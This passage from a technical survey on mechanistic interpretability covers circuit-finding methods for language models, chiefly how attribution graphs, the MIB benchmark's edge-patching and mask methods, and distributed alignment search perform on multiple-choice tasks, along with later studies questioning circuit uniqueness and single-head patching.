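Neurons take much less compute and storage to use, because they are already part of the model. A cross-layer transcoder has to be trained separately, and its size grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, since each feature writes to all later layers. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by several laboratories, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues say that storing a billion tokens of activations from a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes over 130 terabytes. Most researchers therefore have to use a small buffer that they keep refilling.

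Neurons are also more faithful to the model, because they are its own parts and leave no reconstruction error. A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately but compute it differently. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer version hid this interaction by collapsing the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. The arrow from Dallas to Texas may hide a similar interaction. But neuron circuits are approximations too, because RelP's frozen multipliers are exact only for the prompt being analyzed.

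Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. The two neurons in Llama's "Dallas" group respond mainly to Houston and to various places in Texas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Labels based on the texts that activate a neuron can also miss what it does, since Arora and colleagues found that beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity less and less well. Labelling the features in one graph by hand can still take one to two hours. The pipeline by Patel and colleagues labels a graph for 3 to 61 cents, but its labels on arithmetic were too coarse to show the known steps.

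Both methods freeze the attention patterns, so neither explains why a head attends to one token rather than another, which matters a great deal for multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, but Arora and colleagues had not yet tried the same with neurons.

The Dallas question suits these methods because it mainly requires the model to recall facts, and much of that recall happens in the MLPs. In the corn question, the model mainly has to attend to the right option. An attribution graph would show the letter B arriving at the final position, but studies of attention heads already explain that part better.

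### What outsiders can check

Claude's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiments on it. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes the feature-based method available for open models. The free software builds and displays attribution graphs and runs interventions on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users can also trace Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B on the Neuronpedia website without writing code, and they had made over 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint report. Anthropic published some graphs that it had not yet analysed and invited others to study them.

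Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas result in Gemma 2 2B. To swap Texas for California, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their activation on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer with 30.3%. An intervention this strong might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that normally makes little use of the state. Adding the California features at their ordinary strength, with and without suppressing Texas, could test this.

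Researchers could also use the tool to connect this work to the studies of option letters. They could turn the Dallas question into a multiple-choice question with Austin and Sacramento among the options, replace the Texas features with California features, and see whether the model outputs Sacramento's letter. If it does, the features that supply the answer in open-ended questions also help select the letter. The test would have to let attention patterns change, because heads frozen on Austin's letter would keep copying it.

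## The MIB benchmark: comparing methods for finding circuits

Most of the studies so far chose their own prompts, method of disabling components and measure of success. One team reversed 92% of hint-induced errors with eight heads, while another needed 45 components to carry an answer, but the difference may come from the model, the task or the method. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods fairly by holding everything else fixed.

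Two of MIB's four tasks are multiple choice. One extends the Colors task to 260 questions by adding questions about objects that have a typical colour, such as bananas. The other uses the school science questions from ARC, which are split into an Easy and a Challenge set. The remaining tasks are arithmetic and completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, "Mary". Each task has a public test set and a private one, which researchers can use only by uploading their results to a leaderboard.

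The benchmark uses four language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 gets only 6% of the colour questions right, and 30% if the choice is restricted to the four letters, so there is little point in looking for its multiple-choice circuit. MIB reports circuits only for models that do reasonably well on the task, which are all three newer models on the colour questions, Gemma and Llama on ARC-Easy, and Llama alone on ARC-Challenge.

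### What the matched prompts test

Every question comes with matched prompts that differ from it in a known way. For the colour questions, Mueller and colleagues move the correct answer to another position, replace the option letters with numbers or random letters, change the object, change the colour, or combine some of these. For the ARC questions, they change only the order of the options and the symbols that label them.

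To test a circuit, MIB runs the model on the original question but gives every connection outside the circuit the value it has on the matched prompt. It then compares the logit of the right answer to the original question with the logit of the right answer to the matched prompt. If the circuit contains everything that distinguishes the two prompts, the original answer should still have the higher logit.

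The choice of matched prompt therefore matters as much here as in any patching experiment. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reruns the search on ARC with MIB's public data. Its matched prompts replace the letters with numbers and keep the question and options the same, so if the original answer is B, the matched answer is 2. Because the second option is right in both prompts, the connections outside the circuit still carry that information, and the circuit only has to supply the symbol. A component that raised the scores of all four letters above those of all four numbers would help with this, even though it does nothing to choose between A, B, C and D.

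A circuit can therefore score well on this version of ARC even if it leaves out every component that helps answer the science question. Wiegreffe and colleagues found the same split in Olmo, where a patch that changed the position of the correct option took effect at layer 24, while a patch that changed the symbols took effect only at layer 29.

### Edge attribution patching

MIB describes a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can change what one component passes to another without changing its other connections.

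Patching each edge separately would be the obvious way to measure its importance, but GPT-2 Small already has about 32,500 edges, and each needs its own run for every pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the original prompt, $a'_u$ is its output on the matched prompt, and $m$ is the logit difference between the two answers. The last factor is the slope of $m$ with respect to the input of component $v$.

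Suppose an early head writes a single number, 2 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the matched one, and each unit added to a later head's input raises the logit difference by 0.4. The edge between the two heads scores $(2 - 0.5) \times 0.4 = 0.6$, so patching it should lower the logit difference by about 0.6. Real heads write vectors, so the product is a dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the numbers needed to score every edge.

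The estimate is first-order, meaning it treats the slope as constant between the two values. Integrated gradients, which QRNCA also uses, correct for this by averaging the slope over several points (five in MIB). If the slopes were 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the average would be 0.7 and the edge's score would rise from 0.6 to 1.05.

This correction has two versions. One blends only the input embeddings of the two prompts, and the model computes everything else from the blend. The other blends the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so it needs about 32 times as many runs for a model with 32 layers.

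### Learned masks

Gradient methods score each edge separately, whereas learned-mask methods evaluate edges together by training an on-off switch for every edge. MIB includes one such method, Uniform Gradient Sampling, which learns a probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. During training, it mixes an edge's normal value with its value from the matched prompt in varying proportions, most often for edges whose probability is near one half. The training objective penalises both the gap between the masked model's output probabilities and the full model's, and the number of edges kept.

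This method needs so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could not run it on their larger models with an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, even one prompt at a time.

### Two scores for circuits of different sizes

Any method looks better if it can keep more of the model, so MIB tests each one at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. At each size it computes faithfulness, where 1 again means that the circuit matches the full model. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges. The two scores are

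$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance from the full model, and 0 is best.

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 when they include up to 10% of the model's edges, 1.2 from 10% to 50%, and 1 above that. Its CPR is $0.06 + 0.48 + 0.5 = 1.04$ and its CMD is $0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12$. A faithfulness of 1.2 means the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer. CPR therefore suits a search for components that help the model answer correctly, while CMD suits a search for all the components behind its behavior, including those that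 hurt. Mueller and colleagues also select the edges with the highest scores for CPR, but those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

Random circuits score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. A method would get these scores if its circuits had zero faithfulness with up to half of the model's edges, and faithfulness then rose linearly to 1 as the rest were added. This suggests that a random half of the edges is useless for these tasks.

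Very small circuits barely affect either score, because sizes from 0.1% to 1% cover less than a hundredth of the range. A method that failed completely on circuits with up to 1% of the edges and worked perfectly on those with 2% or more would have a CMD of about 0.015, better than any multiple-choice result in the benchmark. But 2% of the edges is 650 connections in GPT-2 Small and far more in Llama, which is a lot for a person to interpret.

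### Results on multiple-choice questions

These are the CMD scores on the public test sets:

| Method | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Gemma | Colours, Llama | ARC-Easy, Gemma | ARC-Easy, Llama | ARC-Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
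| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Single output entries instead of edges, with integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.36 | – | – | – | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues rank integrated gradients over inputs first across the whole benchmark, but on multiple choice this correction makes little difference. Averaged over the six columns, plain edge attribution patching has a CMD of 0.095 and the corrected version 0.108. The order reverses on the private test sets, where the plain version has 0.125 and the corrected one 0.107. The colour task has only 50 questions in each test set, so a gap this size may be noise. The correction helps mainly on the name task, where it reduces Qwen's CMD from 0.15 to 0.02.

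Selecting edges helps much more. The alternative in the table selects single entries of the components' output vectors. A selected entry reaches every later component, and MIB counts it as a small share of all the component's outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues think that such circuits do poorly because they can't be as sparse as circuits made of edges. On ARC, Llama's circuits of this kind score barely better than random edges. But this approach has the highest CPR for Llama on the colour questions, 1.87 compared with 1.05 for integrated gradients over inputs. Its circuits favour the right answer almost twice as strongly as the full model does, so the approach is good at finding helpful components but poor at reproducing the model.

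Exact patching does worse on Qwen than all the methods that only estimate its results. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow. They also point out a deeper problem: the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.

Nobody knows the true circuit in any of these models, so the team trained a small six-layer model to do the name task through a circuit they had specified in advance. They measured how often each method ranked an edge from that circuit above an edge outside it. Even the best method, integrated gradients over activations, did so only 81% of the time. Plain edge attribution patching did so 73% of the time and exact patching 28%, where chance would give 50%.

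### New entries in 2025

The BlackboxNLP workshop turned MIB into an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined the edge scores of several existing methods. Their best version averages the scores from three gradient methods and a learned mask that starts from gradient scores. For Qwen on the colour questions, its CMD is 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the best method in the original benchmark.

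Another team noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some samples of questions and negative on others. They resampled the training questions, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and controlled the share of edges with positive scores. This lowered CMD from 0.04 to 0.03 for Gemma on ARC-Easy. For Llama on the colour questions, CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain edge attribution patching, though CPR was good, at 1.22.

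Brunello, Sassella and Carman (2025) scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. Their method worked well on the name task in GPT-2, but on the colour questions in Qwen its CPR was 0.45, compared with 0.27 for random edges and 1.16 for integrated gradients over inputs.

The competition produced small gains on multiple choice, and no method was best in every setting, as Arad and colleagues also conclude. Many entries cover only the smaller models, and the comparison doesn't include running time.

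### Looking for the position of the right option

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter but not what information they carry. MIB's second track tests for a specific variable, which Mueller and colleagues take from a simple hypothesis about how models answer multiple-choice questions. Under this hypothesis, the model first computes the correct option's position in the list, similar to the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues found, and then looks up the symbol at that position.

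They test it with interchange interventions, in which a run on one prompt receives the value of one variable from a run on another. Suppose the two prompts are

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | A. grey | B. yellow | C. blue | D. pink | B |
| Other prompt | E. grey | Z. blue | F. yellow | L. pink | F |

If the researchers copy only the position of the correct option into the base run, the hypothesis predicts that the model will answer C, the third letter in the base prompt. If they copy the answer symbol, the hypothesis predicts F. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the predicted output. The test excludes questions that the model got wrong in either version.

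Copying the whole residual stream at a position would usually transfer several things at once. Distributed alignment search instead learns which directions carry the variable. It puts $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 into the columns of a matrix $Q$ and replaces only the part of the vector along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + QQ^\top (h' - h)$$

Here $h$ comes from the base prompt and $h'$ from the other prompt. Training adjusts $Q$ so that the model gives the predicted output as often as possible. Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the place of the right option, and half as many directions as the stream has entries for the answer symbol.

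The directions need not line up with individual entries of the vector. Suppose the stream has two entries, $x$ and $y$, with the place encoded in $x + y$ and the symbol in $x - y$. Replacing $x$ alone changes both variables, but replacing the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes only the place.

### Learned directions, raw entries and autoencoder features

Mueller and colleagues compared learned directions with several ready-made units, and trained a mask to pick the best units of each kind. They call the raw entries of a vector neurons, although these are entries of the residual stream and not the MLP neurons discussed earlier. The table gives the score for the place of the right option at the best layer:

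| What the researchers copied | Colours, Gemma | Colours, Llama | Colours, Qwen | ARC-Easy, Gemma | ARC-Easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 93% | 91% | 100% | 88% | 84% |
| Selected raw entries | 84% | 73% | 99% | 80% | 82% |
| Selected principal components | 81% | 74% | 100% | 81% | 83% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 65% | 65% | – | 70% | 67% |
| The whole vector | 77% | 68% | 99% | 74% | 72% |

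Learned directions do best or tie for best in every column, partly because they are the only units in the table trained for this variable. Surprisingly, sparse-autoencoder features do worse than raw entries and, at the best layer, worse than copying everything. The autoencoders came from public collections trained on general text, so they may have no single feature for "third option" and may split it over many features that also respond to other things. This result gives studies that rely on such features a reason to check how much of the relevant signal the autoencoder's features contain.

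In the shared task, one team submitted two extensions of distributed alignment search that add nonlinear functions. The more flexible one raised the best score in Llama on the colour questions from 91% to 94%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't have. Probes have the same problem, but it is easier to overlook here because these methods intervene on the model and so appear to give causal evidence.

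### Where the position variable sits

In the benchmark's preprint, Mueller and colleagues mapped the two variables in Gemma 2 2B by layer at two tokens: the letter in front of the right option and the last token of the prompt. The position of the right option first appears at the letter. In the middle layers it moves to the last token, where the answer symbol appears in later layers. This order matches their hypothesis and agrees with what Wiegreffe and colleagues saw in Olmo and Wong and colleagues saw in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

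The early signal at the letter, however, may only reflect the letter's place in the list. Because of causal masking, the vector there can hardly encode that "yellow" is right, but it can encode that the letter is second. The researchers chose this token because they knew which option was right. If they replace "second" with "third" there, the model may later select the second option as usual, read its place as "third" and output C. The intervention then succeeds even though the vector at the letter doesn't encode which option is right. Only the signal at the last token is good evidence that the model has selected an option.

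The test also doesn't cover the hardest step, which is getting from the text to the position of the correct answer. The hypothesis assumes that the model can do this and leaves open how. Copying a position from one prompt to another can show that the model uses the variable, but not how it compared "yellow" with "blue" or worked out a science question.

### Two circuits for the same task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a small circuit with a faithfulness of 1 may not be the only mechanism behind a behaviour. The paper studies GPT-2 Small on the name task, which is not multiple choice but does require the model to prefer one of two names.

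They trained a mask to find a first circuit, then trained a second mask with an added penalty for every edge it shared with the first circuit. Unlike MIB, they set all connections outside a circuit to zero, so that each circuit had to work by itself.

| | Edges | Share of all edges | Accuracy | Accuracy of the model without these edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circuit | 1,158 | 3.56% | 100% | 46.2% |
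| Second circuit | 1,289 | 3.97% | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. As the team found more circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with three edges, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

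Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all of them part of its normal operation. This would differ from backup behaviour, where a component takes over only after another fails. The last column of the table makes the claim harder to accept. Removing the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second circuit's edges and nearly all the rest of the model in place, yet accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. If the second circuit were doing the task in parallel, it should have kept accuracy up. Perhaps the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or perhaps it works only when the other 30,000 edges are turned off.

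The training method may also create some of the variety. It can set 32,500 switches and only has to make the right name more likely than the wrong one, so it could find connections that can do the task but that the full model doesn't rely on. Tests in a realistic setting, where the excluded edges keep values from matched prompts, would reduce this risk.

A circuit that can do the task alone is not necessarily the only one that can. Chen, Jin and colleagues criticise MIB for assuming that smaller and smaller circuits converge on one essential core. MIB's scores don't strictly need that assumption, since two different circuits could both get the top score. It becomes a problem when a researcher treats the highest-scoring circuit as a complete list of the parts involved. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good automatic measure of whether a circuit is complete, except in the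 small model with a known circuit.

### Different edges, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a less radical reading of such differences. They used a copying task, again not multiple choice, in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears early in the prompt and the model has to continue a later "A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran an automated circuit search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

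The models seem to copy rare and common words in the same way, although circuits from different bands had different edges and those for rare tokens were larger. Even repeated searches within the same band produced different edges. Edges found for one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team could also exchange internal activations between bands without disrupting the copying.

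To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised pairs. These models did use different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave the same result as the copying task. The tests could have missed accuracy differences below about one to three percentage points, and they did not measure differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

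So a search that returns a different circuit each time may be selecting among interchangeable edges. This explanation fits the copying task well, but it fits the two name-task circuits less well because they share hardly any edges, and nobody has yet tested whether they perform the same computation.

Researchers often test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in it, even if the search selected only one of them. In the Pythia models, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. MIB avoids this inflation by counting all of a component's connections towards the circuit's size when it includes the whole component.

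The distinction between heads and edges also matters for multiple choice. The LessWrong author found the same top heads whether the question or the options came first, but compared only lists of heads. Two circuits can connect the same heads differently, so comparing edges might have shown a difference. Even that difference would not have proved that the models use another method. A better test is to check whether the circuit found for one order works for the other.

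### Does the type of attention matter?

Researchers usually expect circuits to be harder to find in larger models. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention matters more. In ordinary attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads with separate queries share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. The study compares three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen 2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. None of its tasks is multiple choice. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, one after another, to do 80% of the possible damage:

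| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | more than 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that every model in the family knew | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The numbers for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model are uncertain, because Venkatesh's text gives eight heads where the table gives one.

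The gap between the families is large, but they also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Removals may also differ in size between the families. In Qwen 2.5 7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one set disables all seven.

It's also doubtful that a single head performs these tasks. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer for both names and facts. Removing it could damage something that every task needs, such as information about which tokens are next to each other. Testing the models on ordinary text with the head removed would show whether the damage is specific to these tasks.

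Other results provide little evidence that grouped attention makes circuits easy to find. On MIB's name task, integrated gradients over inputs scored 0.03 for GPT-2, which has ordinary attention, and between 0.01 and 0.04 for the three newer models, which have grouped attention. In the study of hints, the effect in Qwen 2.5 14B was spread over many heads. A convincing test would be to train two models that differ only in their type of attention.

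### Interactions that patching one head at a time can miss

If patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, a circuit diagram represents that effect as a fixed property of the head, but the effect could be different once an earlier head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one head at a time generally can't determine whether the effect depends on earlier heads.

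Take an early head with output $a$ and a later head with output $b$ that depends on it through $b = 0.5a + 1$. On the original prompt $a = 2$, so $b = 2$. Now consider two accounts of how the heads determine the logit difference:

$$m_1 = a + b, \qquad m_2 = a + b + (a - 2)(b - 0.5a - 1)$$

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Set the early head to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
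| Set the later head to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The extra term is zero whenever the early head keeps its original value or the later head responds normally. Patching one head always leaves one of these conditions true, so only changing both heads reveals the difference.

Patching one head at a time misses more possible accounts as the number of heads grows. When the connections are linear, like this one, and accounts may include products of up to three outputs, this method leaves 30% of the dimensions of the possible accounts unconstrained for two heads, and 71.4% for five. The softmax in attention makes the connection nonlinear, and in that idealised case no term of this kind stays completely hidden.

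In trained models, Kadu and colleagues found that the evidence was weak rather than absent. They patched pairs of attention layers in 185 runs of GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks, each with two competing answer tokens. In 171 runs, patching both layers together made the interaction they predicted from the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching them separately.

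An interaction that is hard to see may be small. Kadu and colleagues tested this directly on two connected heads from the GPT-2 name circuit. They measured the effect of replacing the later head's output, first with the earlier head unchanged and then with it patched. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so an effect of 0.5 would become roughly 0.51 or 0.49. A preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts also met the team's criteria for a small change. For this pair, researchers can therefore use the effect measured by ordinary patching whether or not the earlier head is also patched. The team calls the result exploratory, in part because the comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

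Nobody has run this four-way test on heads that produce an option letter. Edge attribution patching has the same weakness as patching single heads, because it scores each edge while all the others keep their original values. Learned masks change many edges together, but they did no better on MIB's colour questions.

Researchers could start with Llama 3 8B, where head L17 H24 passes on the identity of an option and later heads presumably use that to fetch the letter. They could replace the output of L17 H24 with its output on a question that has a different answer, and measure whether a later head's contribution to the letter changes. If it does, adding up the heads' separate scores will give wrong predictions when the model selects a different option, which is the case that matters most.
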